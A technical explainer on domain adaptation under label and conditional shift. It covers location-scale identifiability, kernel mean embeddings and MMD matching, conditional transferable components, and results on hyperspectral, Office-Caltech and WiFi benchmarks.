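A single normally distributed feature fails the 2013 condition. Suppose that a blood marker has these distributions at the source hospital:

- uninfected patients: mean 10, standard deviation 2
- infected patients: mean 18, standard deviation 4

At the target hospital, 70% of the readings come from a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, and 30% from one with mean 24 and standard deviation 4. Two explanations reproduce this mixture exactly:

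| Explanation | Uninfected readings become | Infected readings become | Target prior of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes keep their order | X + 2 | X + 6 | 0.30 |
| Classes change places | 2X + 4 | 0.5X + 3 | 0.70 |

If the first explanation is true, the best classifier is wrong for about 1.6% of patients, and a classifier based on the second explanation would be wrong for the other 98.4%.

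This happens because a scale and a displacement can turn any normal distribution into any other. Under the transformations in the table, 2X + 4 for uninfected patients and X + 6 for infected patients have the same distribution, which violates linear independence. A mixture of normal distributions can be separated into its components in only one way, so the remaining ambiguity is which component belongs to which class. With ten classes and ten distinct components, there are about 3.6 million possible assignments.

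Normality isn't essential to the problem. Any two classes whose feature has the same shape can change places, as two uniform distributions can.

### Two normal features

A second feature can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two markers have a correlation of 0.2 among uninfected patients and 0.8 among infected patients. Rescaling and shifting each marker within a class can't change the absolute value of that class's correlation. The target component with a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 must therefore be the infected class, wherever its readings now lie.

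This example satisfies the full condition if we exclude zero scales and zero combinations. Every transformed version of the uninfected class has an absolute correlation of 0.2, and every transformed version of the infected class has one of 0.8, so no normal distribution can be a version of both. Any finite set of different normal distributions is linearly independent, so a nonzero combination of versions of one class can't cancel a nonzero combination of versions of the other.

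If negative scales are allowed, the correlations must differ in absolute value. Otherwise, reversing the sign of one feature can swap the correlations of two classes, such as 0.5 and −0.5. This cannot happen if all scales must be positive.

An identifiable shift can still be hard to estimate. Suppose we already knew which of the two groups each target patient belonged to. At 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.8 would take about 13 patients from one group, while distinguishing 0.50 from 0.55 would take about 1,650. The actual problem is harder because the groups have to be estimated too.

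Gong and colleagues (2016) derive a bound that describes what happens near a violation. It is for two classes and for features whose class distributions do not change, but they expect the location-scale case to work similarly. They use a kernel to represent distributions as points in a function space, so that D_0 and D_1 have lengths and an angle θ between them. Let J be the squared distance between the constructed and target feature distributions. The squared distance between the two joint distributions of features and classes is then at most

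J if θ ≤ 90°, and 2J / sin²θ if 90° < θ < 180°.

At 170°, the error in the joint distribution can be up to 66 times the visible mismatch J. At 180°, the differences point in opposite directions and can cancel completely, so the bound no longer applies.

They argue that such cancellation is rare when the class causes the features, since there is no reason for the classes to change in exactly opposite ways. But D_0 and D_1 also depend on the solution the method chooses. In the example with one marker, the cancellation comes from fitting the classes in the wrong order, so it can happen without anything unusual at the target hospital.

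### More flexible transformations

Allowing more kinds of change makes the assumption more realistic but can make the shift impossible to identify. Qiu and colleagues replace the separate scales with any invertible matrix, so that a new feature can be a mixture of several old ones. Such a matrix can give two features of a normally distributed class any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so the two classes with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 could again change places. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem because they have labelled target cases.

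*Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the independence condition to changes represented by a neural network. The network generates features from a class, random noise and a hidden variable θ that differs between domains, such as the illumination of a photograph. As before, the condition must hold for every pair of values of θ that the model allows. The paper uses the same λ and λ' for all classes. This is sufficient if the priors are fixed, but if the priors change, λ and λ' must be allowed to differ by class, as in the 2016 version.

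Zhang and colleagues (2015), who model each target class as a mixture of known source distributions, describe linear independence as the generic case for continuous features because the distributions of such features belong to an infinite-dimensional space. This argument is less reassuring for location-scale changes, where the condition fails if even one pair of transformations makes two classes coincide. Two normal classes with one feature always violate it, while two normal classes with several features usually satisfy it because their correlations differ.

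Later work has kept versions of the condition. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) requires only the target class distributions to be independent, but adds assumptions about how classes correspond between domains. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* assumes that the changes in the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent.

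### Changes that the assumption excludes

The assumption puts no limit on how far a class can move, but it excludes even small changes of other kinds, such as rotations. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, rotating them by 45 degrees gives them a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the direction. Rescaling each feature separately cannot do that. Rotating a photograph is a different operation, but it also generally breaks the assumption, because it moves content between pixels.

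Gong and colleagues (2016) tested a related failure on simulated data, applying location-scale changes to five features and an affine transformation to two, and leaving the other three unchanged. The 2013 method performed poorly, which they attribute to its inability to match the two affine-transformed features. They also argue that many real features are too noisy to match this way, and propose using only the components that transfer. Kun Zhang, who led the 2013 work, co-authored this criticism and the 2015 and 2018 papers, which also call the assumption potentially too restrictive.

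A class can also acquire a new peak or a different shape. Return to the source hospital's blood marker, and suppose that half of the target patients are infected. Half of these infected patients have a mild new strain, and their readings have the same distribution as those of uninfected patients. All other readings are distributed as before. The target features are then

0.75 × (source uninfected distribution) + 0.25 × (source infected distribution)

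An infection prior of 0.25 with both classes unchanged reproduces this mixture exactly, although the true prior is 0.50. Adding a second marker with class-specific correlations would not help if mild cases resembled uninfected patients on both markers. The linear-independence condition would hold and the location-scale solution would be unique but wrong, because the infected class has changed in a way that the location-scale assumption excludes.

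As with label shift, a poor match to the target features can refute the assumption, but a good match can't confirm it. Labelled cases from both domains allow a direct check, which standardizes each feature within each class and domain by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the assumption holds, each class's standardized features have the same joint distribution in both domains, apart from possible sign reversals. In the example, the infected patients would fail this check because their target readings combine two groups.

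### Preferring the smallest transformation

When several transformations match the target equally well, a common fallback is to choose the one that changes the source least. Gong and colleagues (2016) do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that their method minimizes. For a single feature, it is

λ_S × average of (w(y) − 1)² + λ_L × average of b(y)²

where the averages are over the source examples. In their experiments, λ_S is 0.001 and λ_L is 0.0001. They penalize displacements less because they found that classes usually move more than they stretch.

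For the blood marker, the penalty gives the following values if half of the source patients are infected:

| Explanation | Average of (w − 1)² | Average of b² | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes keep their order | 0 | 20 | 0.00200 |
| Classes change places | 0.625 | 12.5 | 0.00188 |

The penalty is smaller for the explanation in which the classes change places. If the laboratory reports the same patients' readings in a unit ten times as large, all displacements become ten times smaller and the scales stay the same. The order-preserving explanation then has the smaller penalty, 0.00002 compared with 0.00064. Standardizing the features first would remove the dependence on units, but the analyst would still have to choose how heavily to penalize stretching a class relative to moving it.

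The penalty will often help if small changes are more common than large ones, which may well be the case, and it makes the estimates more stable when the data are noisy. However, the unlabelled data contain no evidence that smaller changes are more likely, and the penalty can favour the wrong answer even when the units are not in question. With the binary test, leaving the results unchanged is always a smaller transformation than reversing them, so if a hospital's software had reversed the coding, the method would wrongly attribute the change to an outbreak. Kirchmeyer and colleagues instead assume explicitly that the correct pairing of source and target classes has a total distance no larger than that of any other pairing.

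## Estimating the shift with kernel embeddings

The location-scale method mainly minimizes the mismatch between the altered source features and the target features, with a small added penalty on large transformations. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* measures this mismatch with kernel mean embeddings, which represent each distribution as a point in a function space. The mismatch is the distance between the two points.

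### Distributions as points

Most of the methods in this line of work measure the similarity of two cases with the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. Every positive definite kernel, including this one, corresponds to a map ψ that sends each case to a point in a function space, where k(x, x') is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(x'). The kernel mean embedding μ_P of a distribution P is the average of ψ(x) over P. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the distance between μ_P and μ_Q, and its square contains nothing but averages of kernel values:

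MMD²(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose the source readings are 9 and 11, the target readings are 7 and 13, and σ = 2. If each reading is also paired with itself, the average similarity is 0.80 within the source, 0.51 within the target and 0.37 between source and target. The squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57.

Both samples have a mean of 10. The linear kernel k(x, x') = xx' compares only means, so it would give an MMD of 0. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, call a kernel characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel has this property and the linear kernel doesn't. The identifiability theorems in the previous section require a characteristic kernel because they apply only when the feature distributions match completely.

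The method also needs an embedding for each class. The conditional embedding operator maps a class y to μ_y, the embedding of P(X|Y=y). With a finite number of classes, it amounts to a list of points, one per class, and the embedding of a mixture is the average of these points weighted by the class frequencies. If there are two classes and their features have not changed, the prior that brings the mixture closest to the target embedding μ_T is

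π̂ = ⟨μ_1 − μ_0, μ_T − μ_0⟩ / ‖μ_1 − μ_0‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For the binary hospital test, with positive rates of 80% and 20% in the two classes and 62% in the target, this gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, the same answer as the confusion-matrix estimator. The denominator is the squared MMD between the two classes. When the classes overlap heavily it is close to zero, and small errors in the embeddings then cause large errors in the prior.

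### Avoiding density estimation

Older methods in remote sensing estimated the distributions themselves. *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data* (Tuia, Persello and Bruzzone, 2016) describes work from 2001 that updated a classifier for a new image by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the unlabelled pixels with EM. This becomes difficult with many features. An unrestricted normal distribution over 145 features has 145 means and 10,585 variances and covariances, so 14 classes would need about 150,000 parameters. A histogram with only two bins per feature would need about 4 × 10⁴³ cells.

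Computing the MMD requires only the similarity between pairs of cases, however many features each case has. Muandet and colleagues note in their review that estimating an embedding is easier than estimating the distribution itself. For a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared error of an embedding computed from n cases is at most 1/n, regardless of the number of features.

A change can still be hard to detect when there are many features. Suppose that all features are independent and normal with variance 1, that σ is the median distance between cases, and that the mean of one feature rises by one standard deviation. The squared MMD is about 0.03 with 10 features and 0.002 with 145. Two samples of 500 cases from the same distribution have an expected squared MMD of about 0.0016, so the change would be hard to see among 145 features. If all 145 features rose by one standard deviation, as they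 might under brighter light, the squared MMD would be about 0.27.

### The algorithm

Let x_i and y_i be the features and class of source case i, and let z_j be the features of target case j, with n source and m target cases. The method transforms each source case to x̃_i = w(y_i) · x_i + b(y_i), gives it the class weight β(y_i), and minimizes

J = ‖ (1/n) Σ_i β(y_i) ψ(x̃_i) − (1/m) Σ_j ψ(z_j) ‖²

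plus the penalty for scales that differ from 1 and displacements that differ from 0. The weights can't be negative, and their average over the source cases must be 1, so that the implied target priors π(y) = β(y) P_S(y) add up to 1.

The search starts from some initial transformation, such as no change, and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the scales and displacements fixed and find the best class weights.
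2. Hold the class weights fixed and improve the scales and displacements by gradient steps.

Step 1 is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. In terms of the priors, the objective is

J = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π(y') A(y, y') − 2 Σ_y π(y) r(y) + constant

Here A(y, y') is the average kernel value between the transformed cases of classes y and y', and r(y) is the average between the transformed cases of class y and the target cases. The problem has only one unknown per class. Step 2 takes more computation because the kernel values must be recomputed whenever the transformation changes. With 500 source and 400 target cases, J contains 450,000 of these values.

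When the search ends, we train the final classifier on the transformed source cases, with each case's loss multiplied by its class weight.

The 2013 version of J computed the embedding of the reweighted source through an estimate of the conditional embedding operator, which introduces an extra n × n matrix, Ω. Gong and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the weighted average of ψ(x̃_i) already gives the required embedding, so Ω can be dropped. Dropping it also removes a distortion that is worst for rare classes. With the usual regularized estimate of the operator, and a class kernel that is 1 for equal classes and 0 otherwise, Ω multiplies the weight of a class with n_y cases by n_y / (n_y + cn), where c is the regularization constant. If n = 500 and c = 0.01, the factor is 0.98 for a class with 250 cases and 0.80 for a class with 20.

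The single blood marker from the previous section, whose target readings fit two explanations equally well, illustrates how the two steps interact. With σ = 5 and unlimited data, step 1 gives these results for four possible transformations:

| Uninfected readings become | Infected readings become | Estimated prior of infection | Remaining J |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| X + 1 | X + 3 | 0.37 | 0.008 |
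| X + 2 | X + 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2X + 4 | 0.5X + 3 | 0.70 | 0 |

The first row is the label-shift estimate, which is wrong under either of the last two explanations. Moving both classes halfway to their positions in the third row reduces the mismatch and brings the prior closer to 0.30. J is also zero in the last row, where the classes swap places.

### Local minima and kernel width

With the transformation fixed, J is convex in the class weights, so step 1 can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. J is not convex in the scales and displacements. Alternating between the steps never has to increase J, but the result can depend on the starting point.

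This can be a problem even when the shift is identifiable. Suppose we add the second marker from the previous section, so that the correlation between the markers is 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other. A solution that swaps the classes can still match the mean and spread of both target groups and get only the correlations wrong. If the groups are equally common and far apart, and σ is one standard deviation of each marker, J is only about 0.01 at that solution. To reach the correct one, the gradient steps would have to move both classes away from groups they already nearly match. Tuia and colleagues advise that methods without target labels work only if the shift is not drastic. Their example of a drastic shift is a target class whose spectrum becomes identical to that of a different class in the source.

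The kernel width also affects the search. Suppose a class with a standard deviation of 1 has moved by 10 units. If σ = 10, moving the source class one unit toward the target reduces the squared MMD by 0.12. If σ = 1, the reduction is about 0.0000015, so the gradient is almost useless for choosing a direction. But with a very wide kernel, the MMD depends almost entirely on the difference in means. The readings 9 and 11 have the same mean as 7 and 13, and increasing σ from 2 to 100 reduces the squared MMD between the two pairs from 0.57 to 0.0000005. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at any width, but with a finite sample, noise would hide a difference this small.

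A common rule sets the width σ to the median distance between cases. Gong and colleagues used the median over the source examples for object recognition. Zhang and colleagues (2015) used the median rule in most of their experiments but fixed the width at 0.5 in simulations. Neither the median rule nor a fixed width needs target labels. To locate devices from WiFi signals, however, Gong and colleagues tuned the width and other settings on a very small part of the target data, which requires target labels.

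Tuia and colleagues describe circular validation, a way to check an adapted classifier without target labels. The analyst labels the target cases with the adapted classifier, treats them as the source, adapts back to the original source, and compares the resulting predictions with the known source labels. A poor result is a useful warning, but a good result is weaker evidence because the second adaptation can reverse a class swap made by the first.

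### Sample size and the number of parameters

Each class has one weight, plus one scale and one displacement per feature. With 14 classes and 145 features, there are 4,060 scales and displacements but only 13 free class weights. A rare class that supplies 1% of the target cases has little influence on the target embedding, yet its 290 scales and displacements must be estimated from the part of that embedding that the other classes don't explain. The penalty keeps poorly determined values close to no change, so the estimates for such a class may depend more on the penalty than on the data.

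For the class weights, Gong and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse J is at the estimated weights than at the best possible ones, with the other parameters held fixed. The bound depends on the sum of 1/n_y over the classes, plus 1/m. With 14 classes of 100 source cases each, the sum over classes is 0.14. If one class has only 10 cases, the sum rises to 0.23, and that class accounts for 0.10 of it. They give no such guarantee for the linear projection that their method also learns, because their objective is not convex in the projection. The same difficulty applies to the scales and displacements.

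### The 2013 simulations

The 2013 simulations covered four settings, each with 500 training points, 400 test points and 100 repetitions. In one setting, the class frequencies changed and the features within each class changed by a location-scale transformation. Only the location-scale method improved on the uncorrected classifier in that setting. The theory predicts this because the covariate-shift and label-shift corrections leave the source features unchanged.

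Another simulated setting violated the location-scale assumption. This single example can't show how robust the method is, because the effect of a violation depends on the kind of change. In the earlier example of a mild new strain, the untransformed source classes, mixed with the wrong prior, match the target exactly. J and the penalty are both zero there, so the algorithm can't improve on this solution. Other violations leave a mismatch that the user can at least see.

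### Land cover in the Okavango Delta

The 2013 paper's remote-sensing test used a satellite image of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. The image is hyperspectral, meaning that it records the light from each pixel in many narrow wavelength bands. The task was to assign pixels to 14 types of land cover from 145 features. The labelled pixels came from two separate areas, and the experiment adapted a classifier from the first area to the second and then the other way round. The error rates were:

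| Correction | First direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.73% | 26.36% |
| Covariate shift | 20.73% | 25.32% |
| Label shift | 20.41% | 26.28% |
| Location-scale, with class weights | 11.96% | 13.56% |

The location-scale method removed 42% of the errors in one direction and 49% in the other, while the other two corrections gained about one percentage point at most. Changes in the class features were therefore the main problem, and transforming each feature within each class captured much of the change. Tuia and colleagues plot the average spectrum of each class in the two areas of the same image, which also shows the class features shifting.

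The results are weaker evidence about whether the class frequencies changed. A label-shift correction estimates the wrong weights when the class features have moved, so it can fail even if the frequencies also changed. The location-scale method adjusts both the class weights and the class features, and separating their contributions would require a run with the class weights fixed at 1. The frequencies in such data also partly reflect where researchers collected ground samples and may differ from the true land cover.

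The covariate-shift result is also ambiguous, because the correction could fail even if P(Y|X) had not changed. Reweighting cannot create source pixels with spectra that occur only in the target area, and with 145 features, few source pixels may be close to the target ones. The two directions also share an image and labelled pixels, so they are closer to one case study than to two independent tests.

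Tuia and colleagues report an experiment on this image that discarded unstable features instead of transforming them. Features chosen only for how well they separated the classes gave 92.7% accuracy in the source area and 64.4% in the target area. Features chosen for both separation and stability gave 91.0% and 80.7%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2013 ones because this experiment kept only a few of the features. They do support the same diagnosis, since the features that worked best in one area often had different class distributions in the other.

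### Later use in remote sensing

Later remote-sensing work used parts of the method more often than the whole. Claudio Persello joined the original team for a follow-up chapter, *Single-Source Domain Adaptation with Target and Conditional Shift* (2014), which Tuia and colleagues summarize as a set of reweighting and transformation techniques for different kinds of shift. Persello and Bruzzone also used kernel embeddings to select features. Their paper *Relevant and invariant feature selection of hyperspectral images for domain generalization* (2014) used embeddings of conditional distributions to measure how stable a set of features is between domains. *Kernel-Based Domain-Invariant Feature Selection in Hyperspectral Images for Transfer Learning* (2016), their later paper, searched for features that were both stable and informative, and reported good results on two hyperspectral images.

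In *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2018) tested the label-shift part of the 2013 method on satellite images of Zurich, classifying image segments as roads, buildings, trees or grass. They used each of 18 images in turn as the target and up to 17 others as sources. The class frequencies varied considerably, with buildings making up 40% of an image on average (standard deviation 13 percentage points). Even so, accuracy was 60% to 63% with the kernel estimate of the class weights and 61% to 63% without adaptation. On simulated data where label shift held, the same estimator raised accuracy from 79–84% to about 85%.

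This agrees with the Okavango result that class weights alone achieve little on satellite images, but it doesn't test the location-scale transformation. The reason for the failure is also uncertain. Redko and colleagues had to pool the source images for this estimator, and pooling blends class features from different images. Their own method also assumes label shift but keeps the images separate, and it reached 73% with 17 sources, so a violation of the label-shift assumption can't fully explain the failure.

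Since then, remote sensing has largely moved from fixed spectral features to features learned by deep networks. *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (2025) says that performance still drops notably when training and test images differ, and attributes this partly to the cost of labelling enough samples to cover complex scenes.

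## Keeping only the feature components that transfer

The location-scale method has to transform every feature, including those that have changed in some other way. In 2016, Gong and colleagues proposed combining the original features into a smaller set of components. They kept only components whose distribution within each class stays the same or changes by a location-scale transformation.

Suppose a new strain raises two blood markers, A and B, by 15 units each in infected patients and has no effect on uninfected ones. Both markers now have a different distribution among the infected, but the difference A − B has the same distribution as before in each class. A classifier that uses only A − B will work at the target hospital without any information about the new strain. However, it ignores A + B, which is a serious loss if infected and uninfected patients differ mainly in that sum.

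### Choosing the components

Each component is a weighted sum of the D original features. A matrix W with D rows and d columns holds the weights, one column per component, so Wᵀx is the list of d components for a case x. These are conditional invariant components if

P_S(WᵀX|Y) = P_T(WᵀX|Y)

The components WᵀX are conditional transferable components if the equality holds after replacing the source components with w(y) · WᵀX + b(y). The scales w(y) and displacements b(y) now have d entries per class instead of D.

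The columns of W must be orthonormal (WᵀW = I), meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. This prevents the method from using the same component twice. It also excludes W = 0, which would send every case to the same point and make any two domains match.

The projection reduces the number of parameters to estimate for each class. In the Okavango experiment, each class had 290 scales and displacements, and with ten components it would have 20. W would add 1,450 entries, but cases from every class help to estimate them.

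If each class only shifts position, invariant components are easy to find, because any direction perpendicular to all the displacements is invariant. With C classes in D dimensions, there are at least D − C linearly independent directions of this kind, although they may not separate the classes. Other changes may leave no invariant direction at all. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) point out that existing frameworks of this kind assume a suitable transformation exists but don't construct one. They use several labelled source domains to look for features that the class influences through an unchanged mechanism.

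### The objective

Gong and colleagues choose W, the class weights, the scales and the displacements together, by minimizing

J + λT + the penalty on large scale changes and displacements

J is the squared MMD from the previous section, computed on components instead of the original features:

J = ‖ (1/n) Σ_i β(y_i) ψ(w(y_i) · Wᵀx_i + b(y_i)) − (1/m) Σ_j ψ(Wᵀz_j) ‖²

For conditional invariant components, the scales stay at 1 and the displacements at 0.

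The term T is there to preserve information about the class. J alone cannot do this, because a component that is pure noise, with the same distribution in every class and both domains, gives J = 0. The formula is

T = ε Tr[L (K + nεI)⁻¹]

where K contains the kernel similarities between the components of every two source cases, L contains the similarities between their classes, ε is 0.01, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. T estimates how much variation in the class the components leave unexplained. With two equally common classes and a class similarity of 1 or 0, T is about 0.50 if all cases have identical components and 0.02 if the components separate the classes perfectly.

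The experiments used λ = 0.001, so in this example T can change the objective by only about 0.0005. Two reviewers for ICML, the conference that published the paper, asked for more evidence that T helps. The published results contain little such evidence. The version without T was more accurate in 11 of 15 tasks with real data.

The search alternates as in the full location-scale method, with an extra step for W. The final classifier uses the components instead of the original features.

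### When a match identifies the components

The identifiability theorem for conditional invariant components has two conditions. W must be non-trivial, which means that the class distributions of WᵀX are linearly independent. In addition, the functions

κ_y P_S(WᵀX|Y=y) + κ'_y P_T(WᵀX|Y=y), one for each class,

must be linearly independent whenever they are not zero, for any coefficients κ_y and κ'_y that are not both zero. If the weighted source components then have exactly the same distribution as the target components, the class-conditional distributions are equal and the weights give the true target prior.

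The proof follows the same steps as the location-scale proof. *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives it in full for a more general case in which some source labels are wrong.

For a given W, the second condition involves only one source and one target distribution per class, whereas the 2013 condition covered every pair of allowed transformations. But the method also searches over W, so the condition has to hold for whichever W it returns, and checking this requires target labels.

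Weighted matching can go wrong when two classes swap their distributions of a feature between the source and the target. Suppose the prior of class 1 is 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. Weighted matching can fit this feature perfectly by estimating a target prior of 0.2 for class 1, and the resulting classifier reverses the classes. Matching without weights would leave a mismatch, so the weights make this mistake easier to make.

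Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with a class has opposite signs in the two domains. Matching such a feature together with a truly invariant component can expose the flip, because the combinations of their values within each class differ between the domains. They use this idea in an algorithm that first learns the invariant components from several labelled source domains.

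### How changes in two classes can cancel

The theorem needs an exact match, which real data never provide. For two classes, Gong and colleagues bound the error left by an approximate match, using the angle θ between the classes' changes. Let μ_S(y) and μ_T(y) be the kernel mean embeddings of the components in class y, and let π' and π be the estimated and true target priors. The change in class y is

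Δ_y = π'(y) μ_S(y) − π(y) μ_T(y)

Without target labels, only the sum of the two changes is visible, and J = ‖Δ_0 + Δ_1‖². With labels, we could measure the mismatch in each class separately and add them up to get M = ‖Δ_0‖² + ‖Δ_1‖². The two are related by

J = M + 2 ‖Δ_0‖ ‖Δ_1‖ cos θ

If θ is at most 90°, the last term is not negative, so M is at most J. At larger angles, the changes partly cancel in the mixture. J is still at least ‖Δ_0‖² sin²θ, the squared distance from the end of Δ_0 to the line along Δ_1, and at least ‖Δ_1‖² sin²θ for the same reason. Adding these inequalities gives M ≤ 2J / sin²θ, the bound mentioned earlier for near-violations of linear independence. If the two changes are equally large, M is J / (1 + cos θ), which is 2J at 120°. At 180°, equal changes give J = 0 however large they are, so the feature distributions can match perfectly even when the distributions within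 each class differ greatly.

Gong and colleagues assume that the class weights are already correct when they argue that such cancellation is rare. If the weights are wrong and the class features haven't changed, the two changes oppose each other automatically, because overestimating one prior means underestimating the other. With a kernel that is 1 for equal results and 0 otherwise, M is then 1.9 times J for the binary hospital test with positive rates of 80% and 20%, and about 50 times J for a weak test with rates of 55% and 45%.

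The step from M to the classifier's error rate is also incomplete. The paper proves that the target error is at most the error on the constructed data plus the L1 distance (the total absolute difference in probability) between the two joint distributions. But M is a squared MMD, and a small MMD does not guarantee a small L1 distance. In the earlier example with source readings at even hundredths and target readings at odd hundredths, the L1 distance is as large as possible, yet the MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel would be close to zero.

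### Why the matching needs class weights

Domain-invariant projection, a 2013 method by Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, also searches for a W that makes the source and target components similar, but it has no class weights. It is equivalent to finding conditional invariant components when the class priors are the same in both domains, but it can choose the wrong components when the priors differ.

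Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with two features and two classes. The prior of class 1 rises from 0.5 in the source to 0.8 in the target. The first feature, X₁, keeps its distribution in both classes. The second, X₂, keeps its distribution in class 2, but its mean in class 1 moves from 3 to 4. X₁ is therefore the component to keep. The squared MMDs are:

| Matching | X₁ (unchanged within classes) | X₂ (changed in class 1) |
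|---|---|---|
| Without class weights | 0.0772 | 0.0238 |
| With class weights | 0.000225 | 0.0644 |

Unweighted matching selects X₂ because its measured discrepancy between source and target is smaller. X₁ looks unstable only because class 1 is more common in the target. For X₂, the change in the class prior can partly cancel the change in the class-conditional distribution. Suppose class 2 has a mean of 5 on X₂. The overall mean is then 4.0 in the source and 4.2 in the target. With the correct weights, 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, the source mean falls to 3.4, and the gap from the target becomes clear.

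The last value in the table, 0.0644, can't come from choosing the weights that fit X₂ best, because leaving every weight at 1 is always allowed and gives a better fit, 0.0238. The value makes sense if the weights are close to the true ones. If a search refits the weights for each candidate component, the contrast between X₁ and X₂ will be smaller than the table suggests, though with normally distributed classes X₂ would generally still not match exactly.

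In a simulation with ten features, the target prior varied from 0.1 to 0.9 while the source prior stayed at 0.5. The error of domain-invariant projection, which uses no weights, rose as the target prior moved away from 0.5, while the weighted method performed well throughout. When the priors were nearly equal, domain-invariant projection did slightly better, because estimating unnecessary weights adds random error.

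In another simulation, the priors were equal and only three of the ten features were unchanged. Conditional transferable components outperformed domain-invariant projection when the methods had to extract more than four components. This is plausible, since a method that cannot transform features has to use changed ones once it has used all the unchanged ones.

### Recognizing objects

The first test on real data used Office-Caltech, a benchmark with ten categories of objects photographed under different conditions. Its four domains are product images from Amazon, webcam images, images from a digital SLR camera (DSLR) and images from the Caltech-256 collection. *SuperCM* (2025) gives the total as 2,533 images, with 8 to 151 per category in each domain. Gong and colleagues represented each image by counts of small visual patterns. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

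| Source → target | Source-only | Full location-scale | Domain-invariant projection | Conditional transferable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Caltech | 41.7 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 41.4 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| Amazon → Webcam | 34.2 | 39.7 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Caltech → Amazon | 51.8 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Caltech → DSLR | 54.1 | 49.0 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Caltech → Webcam | 46.8 | 46.4 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
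| Webcam → Amazon | 31.1 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Webcam → Caltech | 31.5 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 70.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 94.3 |

Transforming every feature made the classifier less accurate than the source-only one in two tasks. The larger drop was from 54.1% to 49.0%, when adapting from Caltech to DSLR. DSLR has only 157 images, so that drop means eight fewer images classified correctly. Still, the transferable components beat the full location-scale method in all nine tasks, by 6.8 percentage points on average.

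On these images, the projection seems to have mattered more than the location-scale transformation, although Gong and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the transformation because the class frequencies hardly changed. Average accuracy was 44.8% for the source-only classifier, 49.1% with the full location-scale method and 53.9% with domain-invariant projection, which doesn't use the transformation. Adding class weights and a transformation to the projection raised accuracy to 55.9%.

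These accuracies are far below current ones. One reviewer had already asked for a comparison using neural network features. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026) reports an average of 97.1% on Office-Caltech, against 98.2% for the best competing method. The 2016 results are still useful for comparing methods that start from the same hand-designed features.

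### Locating a device from WiFi signals

The second test predicted where a device was in the hallways of an academic building from the strength of its WiFi signals. The dataset divides the hallway area into 119 grid cells. Three tasks transferred a model between time periods (t1, t2 and t3), and three transferred it between two devices, each in a different hallway. The table gives the percentage of predictions within three metres of the true location, averaged over ten random samples:

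| Task | Source-only | Full location-scale | Domain-invariant projection | Conditional transferable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 → t2 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| t1 → t3 | 76.4 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 94.8 |
| t2 → t3 | 67.1 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 87.9 |
| Devices, hallway 1 | 60.0 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 87.0 |
| Devices, hallway 2 | 49.4 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Devices, hallway 3 | 48.4 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 82.0 |

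The largest gain over the full location-scale method was in hallway 2, from 77.4% to 87.7%. The location-scale transformation did make a clear difference in these tasks. Even when applied to every feature, it beat domain-invariant projection in four of the six, which fits the idea that devices differ partly in how strongly they register the same signal.

The comparison also included surrogate kernels, a method designed for covariate shift. It did about as well as the transferable components when the time period changed (95.0% against 94.8% from t1 to t3), but much worse when the device changed (64.7% against 87.7% in hallway 2).

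Gong and colleagues used a few target labels to tune the settings for these tasks, so accuracy might be lower when no target labels are available. An ICML reviewer asked whether all the methods were tuned the same way, which matters because a method with more settings can gain more from tuning.

The class priors also barely changed in either dataset, so neither really tests the class weights. Another reviewer suggested measuring the change in P(Y) and relating it to the performance of domain-invariant projection, to see whether the failure in the two-feature example also occurs in real data.

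### Changing the WiFi priors deliberately

Yu and colleagues later resampled the WiFi source data so that the class frequencies differed between domains. They also replaced 40% of the source labels with wrong ones in the time-period tasks and 20% in the device tasks. Conditional invariant components beat domain-invariant projection by just over four percentage points in each time-period task. In the device tasks, the conditional components led by 7.5 points in hallway 1 but trailed by 0.7 and 1.5 points in hallways 2 and 3, where results varied considerably between runs. These results give some support to the class weights, but they are hard to interpret because of the label errors.

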